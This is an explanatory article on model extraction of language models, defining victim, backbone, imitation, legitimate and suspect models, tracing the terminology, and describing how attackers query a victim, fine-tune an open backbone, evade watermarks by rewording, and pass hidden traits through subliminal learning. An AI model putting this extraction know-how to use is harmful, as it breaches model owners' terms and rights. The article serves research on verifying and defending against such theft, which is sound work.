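# Victim, imitation, backbone, legitimate and suspect models in model extraction

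## The five roles a model can play in model extraction

Model extraction means training a new machine-learning model on the answers of someone else's model, without the owner's permission, so that the new model can do what the original does. Researchers also call it model stealing or an imitation attack. It is possible because companies sell access to their models, so a buyer can collect enough questions and good answers to train another model. Researchers distinguish five roles for the models involved: victim, backbone, imitation, legitimate and suspect. Anyone who confuses these roles when running an experiment or judging a claim that one model is a copy of another will compare the wrong models.

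Suppose a company sells access over the internet to a chatbot it built. A rival opens an ordinary account, sends the chatbot 10,000 questions and stores the answers. It then downloads a language model that another developer has published for anyone to use, trains it further on some of the stored material, and sells the result as its own assistant. A third firm downloads the same published model but trains it on transcripts from its own help desk. Both assistants answer customers about as well as the chatbot does, and they sound rather like it. The first company buys access to both and tries to find out whether either came from its chatbot.

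Here the chatbot is the victim, and the published model is the backbone of both assistants. The rival's assistant is an imitation, and the third firm's is legitimate. Until the company knows which is which, both are suspects.

### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The software selects one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), whose definitions of the five roles appear below, uses a version of the open model Llama 2 with about 6.7 billion weights.

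Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the company in the example keeps them on its own machines and offers only black-box access. Customers can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the weights or the training data. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access gives a user the text of the reply, grey-box access adds intermediate values such as token probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights. The paper gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of products behind a web interface, and DeepSeek and Qwen as examples of models that anyone can download.

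Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a much smaller, chosen dataset. It starts from the weights that the earlier training produced and adjusts them. The rival and the third firm both fine-tuned, and they differed only in where their examples came from. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and an owner can permit outsiders to do the same. The rival also used distillation, but this counts as extraction because the company had not agreed to it.

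A watermark here is a statistical pattern that the owner places in the victim's outputs and that a model trained on them tends to pick up. Pang and colleagues add an instruction to each customer's question, telling the model to include some special words in its reply, and the owner keeps a record of those words. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, instead divide the vocabulary into two groups and shift a little probability back and forth between them, following a wave whose frequency only the owner knows. If the company in the example had used either method, the rival's assistant would tend to show the pattern, while the third firm's would not be expected to. The mark has to be in the outputs because, as Pang and colleagues point out, a mark in the victim's weights does not carry over to an imitation, which has its own weights.

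An intruder who copies a model's weights file commits direct theft rather than model extraction, a distinction that *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) draws explicitly. The intruder obtains the victim itself, whereas an imitation is a separate model that may not even share the victim's architecture (its layout of layers and connections). *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "extraction" more broadly, to include recovering training documents that a model has memorised and stealing the hidden instructions that steer a product. Neither requires training a new model, so the five roles do not apply.

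### The definitions

The victim model, which Pang and colleagues write as $M_V$, is the model the attacker targets and whose outputs the attacker can obtain. Their watermark is meant to protect this model, and they also call it the "protected model".

An imitation model, $M_I$, is a model that someone has trained on data from the victim with the goal of making a replica whose performance is comparable to the victim's "in some way". A poor copy is still an imitation, because the definition requires only the goal of making a replica. The performance also need not be comparable on every task, so an assistant that matches the chatbot on medical questions and fails at everything else would qualify.

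The backbone model, $M_O$, is the already trained model that the attacker fine-tunes. Pang and colleagues introduce this role by explaining that attackers generally start from an open model because training a large one from scratch is expensive. Zhao, Li and colleagues list fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model as one way to build the copy, but they also list training it from scratch, which involves no backbone.

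Pang and colleagues define the legitimate model, $M_L$, as one that comes from a foundation model by training on data without a watermark, and they add that it did not use the victim's outputs, however similar its performance. A model trained on answers that the victim gave before its owner switched on the watermark meets the first condition but not the second, and the model labelled $M_L$ in their own experiment is of this kind. A charge of copying depends on the second condition, so a legitimate model is one trained without the victim's outputs. A model trained on the victim's unwatermarked outputs is better called an unwatermarked control.

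A suspect model, $M_S$, is a model that an examiner tests to decide whether it is an imitation or legitimate. Pang and colleagues also use $W_W$ for the watermarked text that an attacker can collect from the victim, and $W_S$ for the suspect's output, on which the examiner bases a verdict.

"Imitation" and "legitimate" do not cover every case. Suppose that employees at the third firm had occasionally pasted the chatbot's answers into their help-desk transcripts. The firm's assistant would then have been trained on some of the victim's output, so it would not be legitimate in the strict sense, yet nobody set out to make a replica. Or suppose that the company had licensed the chatbot's answers to a partner for training. The partner's model would be a student of the chatbot, but no attack would have taken place. A watermark would probably turn up in the partner's model just as it does in the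 rival's, because permission does not change the text. An examiner can hope to detect training on the victim's outputs, but whether that training was an offence depends on contracts and intentions.

### Roles as relations

Each of these words describes a model's relation to another model or product. "Imitation" is short for "imitation of this victim", and a backbone is the backbone of a particular product. Legitimacy is also relative. If the third firm had trained its assistant on answers from a fourth company's chatbot, the assistant would still be legitimate with respect to the first company, but it would be an imitation, or at least a candidate for one, with respect to the fourth.

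The same model or model family can therefore play different roles in different cases. Pang and colleagues use Llama 2 as a backbone for their imitations, but Llama 3, the next generation of the same family, is one of the victims when they measure how much their watermark slows a victim down. A published model used as a backbone may also be an imitation of an earlier victim. Zhao, Li and colleagues cite findings that many well-known closed models and some open ones show a high degree of distillation from the leading commercial models. An imitation can also have several victims. *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Xu and others, who trained on the outputs of several victims at once and produced models better than the originals.

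Whether a model is a "suspect" depends on what a particular examiner knows, whereas the other four roles depend only on how the model was made. The rival knows that its assistant is an imitation, but the company does not, so for the company the assistant is a suspect. The label is not evidence of extraction. An examiner may suspect a model because of a real clue, or merely because it is good and arrived soon after the victim.

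Notation in the literature tends to blur this distinction. Zhao, Wang and Li use $\mathcal{S}$ for both the adversary and the suspect model that the owner is testing. Li and colleagues use $\Theta_a$ for the attacker's model and, in their verification procedure, for the suspect model. This does no harm in a simulated experiment, because the researchers built the imitation themselves and know what it is. In a real dispute, the notation would presuppose that the suspect model is an imitation, which is what the owner is trying to prove. The same symbol can also mean different things in different papers. Pang and colleagues use $M_S$ for the suspect model, while Zhao, Li and colleagues use it for the "surrogate", meaning the imitation.

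### Where the names come from

The vocabulary developed paper by paper, mostly in response to changes in what attackers were doing. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described "model extraction attacks" on a "target model" $f$, in which an adversary with black-box access learns a close approximation $\hat{f}$. The targets were small models such as logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input feature plus a constant. The prediction services in the study returned a precise confidence value with each prediction. That value is a known function of the weights, so an attacker can send $d+1$ random queries to a model with $d$ features and solve for the $d+1$ unknown numbers. Against a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service, 650 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested. This kind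 of attack needs no backbone, because the attacker calculates the copy. The only victims in the paper were stand-ins that the researchers had trained in their own accounts.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) studies large image classifiers, for which solving equations is impractical, and describes the attack as a game between two players. The victim's owner collects images, pays experts to label them, trains a model $F_V$ and offers it as a black box. The adversary sends $F_V$ images of its own choosing and trains a "knockoff" $F_A$ on those images paired with $F_V$'s answers. The adversary doesn't know $F_V$'s architecture, its training data or even what the output categories mean. Ordinary distillation is a special case in which the adversary knows the task, the data and the teacher's inner workings.

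An early example of the backbone appears the same year in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). The paper re-examines the knockoff attack, calling the copy a "surrogate model", and describes an adversary who can use publicly available pre-trained networks as a basis for it. The pre-trained network was then a detail of the set-up and had no name as a role. *Stealing Black-Box Functionality Using The Deep Neural Tree Architecture* (2020) calls the copy a "clone" and extends the two-player game to black boxes of any kind. Its victim is a chip, so the victim need not be a trained model.

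The pairing of "victim" and "imitation model" for systems that generate text comes from machine translation. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent sentences to commercial translation services and trained models on the translations. They treat "imitation" and "victim" as other names for student and teacher, but give two reasons why stealing a model is harder than distilling one. First, the attacker does not know the victim's training data, so its queries will usually fall outside the victim's training domain. Second, most services return only the finished text, so the attacker cannot use the common distillation method of training the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

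These papers all describe attacks, which involve only a victim and a copy. A suspect model becomes necessary when owners want to check a product whose history they do not know. Zhao, Wang and Li include a "suspect model" for that reason. Pang and colleagues compare a suspect with several reference models, so they need all five roles.

Later work has no agreed set of names. Ti and colleagues keep "victim" and "imitation model", while *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit the explanations providers supply with their models' decisions, uses "target" and "surrogate". *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses "victim" and "substitute (clone) model", then replaces the latter with "surrogate" a few lines later. *T2S* (2026), on watermarking, uses "target" and "substitute", with "stolen models" for copies in general. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026)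 uses victim, target, surrogate and stolen model in a single passage describing the attacks. As recently as October 2026, the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) described surrogates as learning from a "victim transcript" and from "teacher responses", which are the same thing. Material for a wider audience is no more consistent. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, uses "cloned or surrogate model" and then "copycat model", and the slides of Dong, Zhao and colleagues, *Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, use clone and surrogate interchangeably.

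| Role | Other names | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | target | Tramèr and colleagues; Zhao, Li and colleagues; *T2S* |
| Victim | teacher | Wallace and colleagues; *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* |
| Imitation | thief, mimic | Pang and colleagues |
| Imitation | knockoff | Orekondy and colleagues |
| Imitation | student | Wallace and colleagues; Zhao, Wang and Li, for the attacker |
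| Imitation | surrogate | *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*; Zhao, Li and colleagues; *SoK* |
| Imitation | substitute | *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*; *T2S* |
| Imitation | clone | *Stealing Black-Box Functionality Using The Deep Neural Tree Architecture*; Dong and colleagues |
| Backbone | base, foundation | Pang and colleagues |
| Legitimate | benign | Li and colleagues |
| Suspect | suspicious | Li and colleagues |

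The terms "surrogate" and "innocent" can mislead. Orekondy and colleagues mention earlier studies in which a "surrogate" is a stand-in that an attacker builds to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. The attacker may never sell such a model or use it to compete with anyone. Pang and colleagues use "innocent" for the backbone before anyone has fine-tuned it, not as a synonym for "legitimate".

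### What each party knows

The people involved in a case of extraction see different parts of it. In the notation of Pang and colleagues the attacker has $\{Q, A, D, A^D\}$. $Q$ stands for the questions it sent and $A$ for the victim's answers. $D$ is the whole training set of the imitation, and $A^D$ is the portion of the answers that went into it. An attacker may discard some of what it collected and mix in material from elsewhere, and two ratios describe the result:

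$$\rho = \frac{|A^D|}{|D|}, \qquad \eta = \frac{|A^D|}{|A|}$$

Say the rival kept 2,000 of the 10,000 answers it collected and added 6,000 examples of its own. The training set then has 8,000 entries, a quarter of them from the victim ($\rho = 0.25$), and the rival used a fifth of the answers it collected ($\eta = 0.2$). The rival chooses both numbers. It can also reword the answers before training to try to damage a watermark. It doesn't know the victim's architecture or training data or, if there is a watermark, which words belong to the watermark.

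The owner knows nearly the reverse. Pang and colleagues give the detector $\{Q, A, WM, W_S\}$, where $WM$ is the record of watermark words and $W_S$ is the suspect's answers to the questions $Q$. The owner gets $Q$ and $A$ from its logs, which tie each question and answer to an account. It does not know $D$, $\rho$ or $\eta$. In the example, the company can put all 10,000 logged questions to the rival's assistant, but the answers to 8,000 of them played no part in the training, and the company cannot tell which. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* adds that a defender typically does not know the method of attack, the copy's architecture, or whether a given query was hostile.

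Logs are of limited help because they record who asked what, but not how the answers were used. The third firm could be a paying customer too, with thousands of logged questions that its staff asked for ordinary reasons. Zhao, Wang and Li give up on preventing extraction because an attacker can behave just like an ordinary user. To find the relevant log entries, the owner must also be able to link an account to the maker of the suspect model. Pang and colleagues describe this as a common assumption in work on verifying theft, but it would fail if the rival had collected its answers through somebody else's account.

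These accounts rarely discuss the maker of a legitimate model separately, although that maker has the best evidence. The third firm knows its whole training set and can say that the set contains none of the chatbot's answers, provided its staff kept to the rules. But it may have commercial reasons not to show the data to a competitor.

An outside examiner, such as a researcher or journalist, is usually in the worst position, with no logs or record of watermark words, only the suspect's answers to questions the examiner has to make up. Some papers assume a much stronger outsider. In Zhao, Wang and Li's proposal, an arbitrator, which they suggest could be law enforcement, has white-box access to both the victim and the suspect, though they also give a version of their test that needs only text. The term "black-box" alone doesn't fully describe a party's access or knowledge. *SoK* makes this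 complaint about a related family of attacks and asks authors to specify which outputs a party sees, how it gets them and what else it knows. In extraction, an owner with logs and a watermark key can establish very different things from a stranger with only a chat window, although both have black-box access to the suspect.

Knowing which backbone the suspect's maker started from can also change the examiner's position. With that knowledge, Pang and colleagues can compare the suspect's outputs with the backbone's and look for a difference that the fine-tuning must have introduced. The maker always knows which backbone it was, while the owner and the outsider often have to guess.

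## Why attackers start from an open base model

An attacker who has collected a victim's answers still needs a network to train on them. The attacker can train a new network from random weights or fine-tune a published backbone. Attackers generally fine-tune because training from scratch is expensive, as Pang and colleagues point out. It costs much more than fine-tuning. Another reason is that the victim's answers contain far too little text to teach a new network to write.

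### The cost of each option

Developers often estimate the computation in a training run with a short rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes during training, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. Predicting one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per weight for each token.

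Take a model with 7 billion weights, roughly the size of the Llama 2 version that Pang and colleagues fine-tune. Suppose its developer pretrains it, meaning that the developer gives it its first long training on general text, and that this text runs to 2 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

Now suppose an attacker fine-tunes the same model on 4,000 of a victim's answers, each 300 tokens long, and goes through them three times. That makes 3.6 million tokens:

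$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{17}$$

Pretraining takes about 560,000 times as many operations as fine-tuning. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need more than six years for pretraining and a little over six minutes for fine-tuning. The number of weights is the same in both stages, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens, not on the model's size.

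The rule is approximate. It undercounts the computation in attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) when a small model reads long inputs, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses a corrected formula instead. The fine-tuning figure also leaves out the questions, which the model has to read too. If they were as long as the answers, fine-tuning would take twice the compute. Corrections of this size are small compared with a factor of half a million.

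The calculation leaves out the fees for querying the victim model, which are probably the larger expense, since six minutes on a rented processor costs very little. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) uses the prices of Google's language services to estimate the fees for its own attacks at about $115 for 87,599 queries to a question-answering model and about $500 for the most expensive attack. The attacker will also have failed runs, but even a hundred of them would leave fine-tuning more than 5,000 times cheaper than a single pretraining run with no failures.

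The other omission is what the base model's developer spent to carry out the $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations and to gather and clean the 2 trillion tokens. Extraction looks cheap because the attacker gets this work for free.

### Too few answers to learn a language from

Even with unlimited computation, the attacker would have only 1.2 million tokens of text from the victim, since training on the same answers three times adds nothing new. Busbridge and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a model makes the best use of a given amount of computation when it trains on about 20 tokens per weight. For 7 billion weights, that means 140 billion tokens, or some 467 million answers. The same rule would match 1.2 million tokens with a model of 60,000 weights. The rule isn't reliable at that size, but it suggests how little the victim's answers could teach an untrained network. A backbone already has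 grammar, vocabulary and a good deal of general knowledge, so the answers only have to change how it uses them.

Krishna and colleagues tested how much starting from a pretrained model helps an attacker. Their victim was BERT-large, a pretrained language model from 2018, fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying paragraph. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The attackers had no SQuAD data. In one version, they took real Wikipedia paragraphs and made nonsense questions by drawing random words from each and putting a word such as "what" in front. In another, the paragraphs were random words too. The attackers then trained their own models on the victim's answers.

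One attacker fine-tuned the published BERT-large, while another trained QANet, a network whose 1.3 million weights all started out random. Krishna and colleagues ran QANet with and without GloVe, a set of numerical descriptions of words that other researchers had already derived from a large body of text.

| Training data | BERT-large, pretrained | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
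| Real questions, correct answers | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Real questions, victim's answers | not given | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs, nonsense questions, victim's answers | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random words throughout, victim's answers | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

When trained on real questions, QANet did as well with the victim's answers as with the correct ones. When the questions were nonsense, QANet with GloVe scored about 20 points lower, whereas the pretrained attacker scored only 4.5 points below the victim. QANet needed real questions because it had no other way to learn what questions look like.

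This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because QANet also differs from BERT-large in design, is far smaller, and scored 11 points lower even on the real data. A cleaner test would train BERT-large from random weights. A network with hundreds of times as many random weights probably wouldn't have learned more from the same nonsense, but the experiment doesn't settle this. Two other results suggest that pretraining helps. Adding GloVe, itself a small amount of pretraining, raised QANet's score by about 5 points on the Wikipedia paragraphs and 13 on the random words. BERT-large also reached 72.4 with only a tenth of the Wikipedia queries, well above QANet's score with all of them.

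Fine-tuning can take tens of thousands of examples when the backbone has learned nothing relevant to the task, even with a much larger model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to predict the outputs of a tiny neural network with 420 random weights, a function that no training text could have contained. The model needed 25,000 to 50,000 examples, depending on which layers they trained, before its predictions accounted for about 92% of the variation in the outputs. If a strong modern backbone needs that many examples to learn one small arbitrary function, an attacker with 4,000 answers can't expect to teach it much that is wholly new.

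### When distilling a new model pays

Developers can also pretrain a new student on a teacher's outputs. Busbridge and colleagues studied this method with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. They found that the student's cross-entropy $L_S$ follows

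$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

where $L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy, $N_S$ the student's number of weights, $D_S$ the number of tokens in the distillation, and $\tilde{L}_S$ the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their data.

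The last bracket describes how well the student can imitate the teacher. When $D_S$ is small, the term $B/D_S^{\beta'}$ is large, and adding weights to the student does not reduce it. The factors in front of the bracket grow as the teacher improves. They account for the capacity gap, the finding that beyond some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it.

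According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation is more efficient than ordinary pretraining only if the computation or tokens used to train the student stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size. The teacher must also already exist or have other uses that justify training it. Given enough data and computation, ordinary pretraining always matches distillation.

An attacker easily meets both conditions, since the victim already exists, somebody else paid for it, and the attacker's budget is tiny. Distillation would therefore beat ordinary training on the same few tokens, but a new network trained on 1.2 million tokens would be poor either way. The study also assumes access to the teacher's probabilities, while most services sell only text. Its results apply much better to a developer distilling its own large model into smaller ones than to an outsider with a customer account.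 Busbridge and colleagues name Google's Gemma among the model families for which pretraining by distillation worked better than ordinary pretraining.

### Choosing the backbone

A larger backbone costs more to fine-tune and to run for customers, but it usually makes a better imitation. Krishna and colleagues tried every combination of BERT-large (24 layers) and BERT-base (12 layers) as victim and attacker. The results on SQuAD with the Wikipedia queries were as follows.

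| Victim | Attacker's backbone | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 81.2 |

Attackers who started from BERT-large did better whichever victim they copied. An attacker who used XLNet-large, a stronger model of a different design, did better still, scoring 89.2 against the BERT-large victim. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the strength of the backbone matters more than whether it matches the victim. Later work on chatbots found that improving the backbone helps more than adding imitation data.

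The last two rows of the table are odd because BERT-base made a better copy of the weaker victim than of the stronger one. Krishna and colleagues explain this by the match between victim and backbone. The capacity gap would explain it equally well, since a small student may learn more from a teacher closer to its own capacity, and these four numbers fit both explanations. The numbers also measure accuracy, not fidelity. An attacker who wanted high fidelity, meaning the same answers as the victim even where the victim is wrong, might have more reason to look for a matching backbone.

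Backbones of similar size can differ a good deal in how much they learn from direct training. Dubiński and colleagues trained two open models to count letters in a list of words, each with two passes through the examples. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 27.3% correct to 97.6%, while Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B went from 9.8% to 80.9%. Someone who tests only one backbone may therefore learn more about that backbone than about how easy the victim is to copy. Pang and colleagues test three backbones (GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 and Mistral), all with ChatGPT as the victim.

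The backbone's licence matters to an attacker who wants to sell the result. Mistral 7B was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required a separate agreement from any company that had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release, and it prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. The victim's terms still apply even if the backbone's licence is permissive. Pang and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT's outputs to train competing models. But with a permissively licensed backbone, a careful attacker gives only the victim's owner grounds for complaint.

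Attackers often can't choose a backbone that matches the victim, because the company behind a closed model has not published the base it started from. An older model from the same developer is no substitute. For example, OpenAI made both GPT-2 and ChatGPT, but GPT-2 is not ChatGPT's base. A match is possible when the victim is a fine-tuned version of an open model, as many smaller companies' products are. An attacker who guesses the base correctly can then start from the same weights as the victim's owner did.

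### When backbone and victim share a base

In that case the imitation can acquire traits that a reader would not find in the answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love owls, asks it to continue lists of numbers, and discards every reply that contains anything else. A student model then trains on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "owl" much more often than a student trained on lists from the same teacher without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same base. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it did not pass when the bases differed, for example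 from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why the base matters. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends it. The teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that are not trained. A student with the same initial weights learns to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, and it becomes able to recognise digits without ever seeing one. Learning the digits moved the teacher's weights, which also changed its spare outputs. For a student that starts from the same weights, an easy way to reproduce that change is to move its own weights in the same direction. From a different starting point, the same change in the spare outputs would generally require different movements.

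A shared base does not guarantee the effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it for Qwen2.5-7B, but found it weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B, though student and teacher shared a base in every case. Even with Qwen, the results varied by trait. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

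In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the effect was robust. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by a number called the rank. The researchers found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in the prompt. It mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the instruction and 12.9% without it.

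Feng and colleagues later corrected part of this. When they chose the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared and the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 LoRA addition named cats in 87% of its answers, against 3% for a student trained with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when there were enough lists, up to a million. The effect is therefore not just a by-product of LoRA, although an attacker who uses LoRA on a modest dataset is more likely to see it.

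The claim that teacher and student *must* share a base has held up less well than the claim that sharing one helps. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to transfer a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions. In five of the six cases, the student's preference fell or stayed about the same, and in the sixth, a preference for dogs rose only from 11.9% to 13.2%. Feng and colleagues successfully transferred a preference for cats from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. After training on a million of the teacher's lists, the student named cats in a few percent of its answers, against none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57 to 80%. They ran each of these settings only once at that scale, but runs on 200,000 lists showed the same gap.

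Traits pass between model families more easily when the training data is ordinary prose. A simpler explanation for this may be that the prose still contains hints of the trait, which a student model of any family can learn from. Feng and colleagues examined a published set of answers from a teacher model with a hidden bias toward Catholicism. Earlier researchers had removed every answer that seemed to refer to it, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A stricter automatic check rejected roughly half of a sample of these.

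The result most relevant to extraction comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model to count letters, then collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary requests after removing anything to do with counting or spelling. When they trained a student with the same base on those answers, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on answers from the Qwen model before its letter-counting training, stayed at 26.6%. A Nemotron student trained the same way scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. The attacker in the earlier example has 4,000 answers, which is not so far from 11,000, so an imitation that shares the victim's base might gain some skill at tasks nobody asked the victim about.

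Text alone does not transfer everything a teacher has learned. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to transfer the teacher's ability to predict the 420-weight network through unrelated text. The student learned part of the function when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. When it was trained only on the words the teacher had chosen, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their values.

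These results should worry people who design extraction tests more than people who own closed models. In an ordinary attack, the victim's answers cover the subject the attacker cares about, so a backbone from any family can learn from their content. A watermark doesn't depend on a shared base either, because it is in the wording the attacker copies. But a researcher who builds both the victim and the imitation from the same open model, which is convenient, may see traits or skills transfer that would hardly transfer in an attack on ChatGPT. Using a backbone from another family in at least some runs would show how much of the result depends on the shared base.

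### Attackers who do not need an open model

The economic argument applies to attackers without their own base model. A large developer has already paid for pretraining, so a downloaded model would save it little and might be worse than what it has. Most developers that rivals have accused of training on their models' outputs are companies of this kind. Their own base model serves as the backbone, and the victim's answers go into its later training. Because that base model is already capable, the contribution of the answers is harder to measure than it is for a small firm that starts from Llama. If the developer mixes the answers into pretraining, there may be no backbone trained without them to compare the result with.

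*Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that relies less on a borrowed base. The victim is a small language model whose service reveals logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. The attacker first recovers part of the victim from these scores, then distils compact students to stand in for the rest. Some of the copy's starting material therefore comes from the victim, much as Tramèr and colleagues could calculate the weights of a simple classifier from its confidence values. An attacker who receives only text does not have these scores, and with a large victim the student would have to learn far more of the network.

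## How the base model is turned into an imitation model

Researchers who test defences against extraction build the imitation models themselves. They choose an ability to copy, assemble prompts, record the victim's answers, clean the resulting pairs, fine-tune a backbone on them and evaluate the result. Each step affects what the finished model can do, and most leave traces that an examiner could later look for. Pang and colleagues carried out all these steps with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, as the victim.

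### Choosing the ability and the prompts

To copy question answering, Pang and colleagues took 4,000 questions from each of two public collections, HC3 and InstructWild. HC3 covers subjects such as finance, medicine, law and psychology, while InstructWild contains varied, open-ended requests. They trained each of their three backbones on each set separately and repeated the process ten times.

An attacker can instead copy a single task. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, did this for tasks such as translating Czech into English or turning a question into a database query. They used one fixed instruction per task and no more than 64 prompts in most experiments. Outside the chosen task, a model made this way probably still behaves much like its backbone. An examiner who tests a copied translation model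 on medical questions may therefore learn a good deal about the backbone but nothing about the victim.

The prompts also leave entries in the victim's logs, but an attacker doesn't always have to query the victim. The HC3 dataset contains ChatGPT's answers alongside those of human experts, so a developer can download it and train on ChatGPT's outputs without opening an account. The victim's owner would then find no matching queries in the logs.

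In an early and influential case, the teacher generated most of the prompts as well as the answers. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions written by people, each with an answer. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with examples from this set to generate more, which produced 52,000 different instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them for three hours on eight processors. The data cost just under $500 and the training less than $100, so here too the queries were the larger expense. A drawback of this method is that the prompts cover the kinds of request the teacher tends to generate, which may differ from what customers ask.

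Taori and colleagues offered Alpaca for academic research and prohibited commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial and OpenAI's terms ruled out using the answers to develop competing models. They did not present Alpaca as an attack, but Pang and colleagues cite it to illustrate extraction. Liang and colleagues misidentify the teacher, describing Alpaca as trained on GPT-4's chat history.

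### Recording and cleaning the answers

Pang and colleagues recorded two answers to each question, one with the instruction that makes the victim include watermark words and one without it. The answers without it became the training data for their unwatermarked control. They used a date-stamped version of the victim, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Anyone repeating the work should also record the version, because providers update their models and a copy may resemble the version it learned from more closely than the current one.

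A recorded answer is only one of many the victim might have given, and an attacker with black-box access doesn't know the settings that control the choice of tokens.

The imitation model picks up the style of the victim's answers as well as their content. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the short answers of its teacher, text-davinci-003. Length alone is weak evidence of copying, since a firm that trains a model on its own brief help-desk replies will also get a brief assistant. Errors are also hard to trace. Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which had lost that status decades earlier. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher did, so a mistake like this could come from the backbone or from the fine-tuning.

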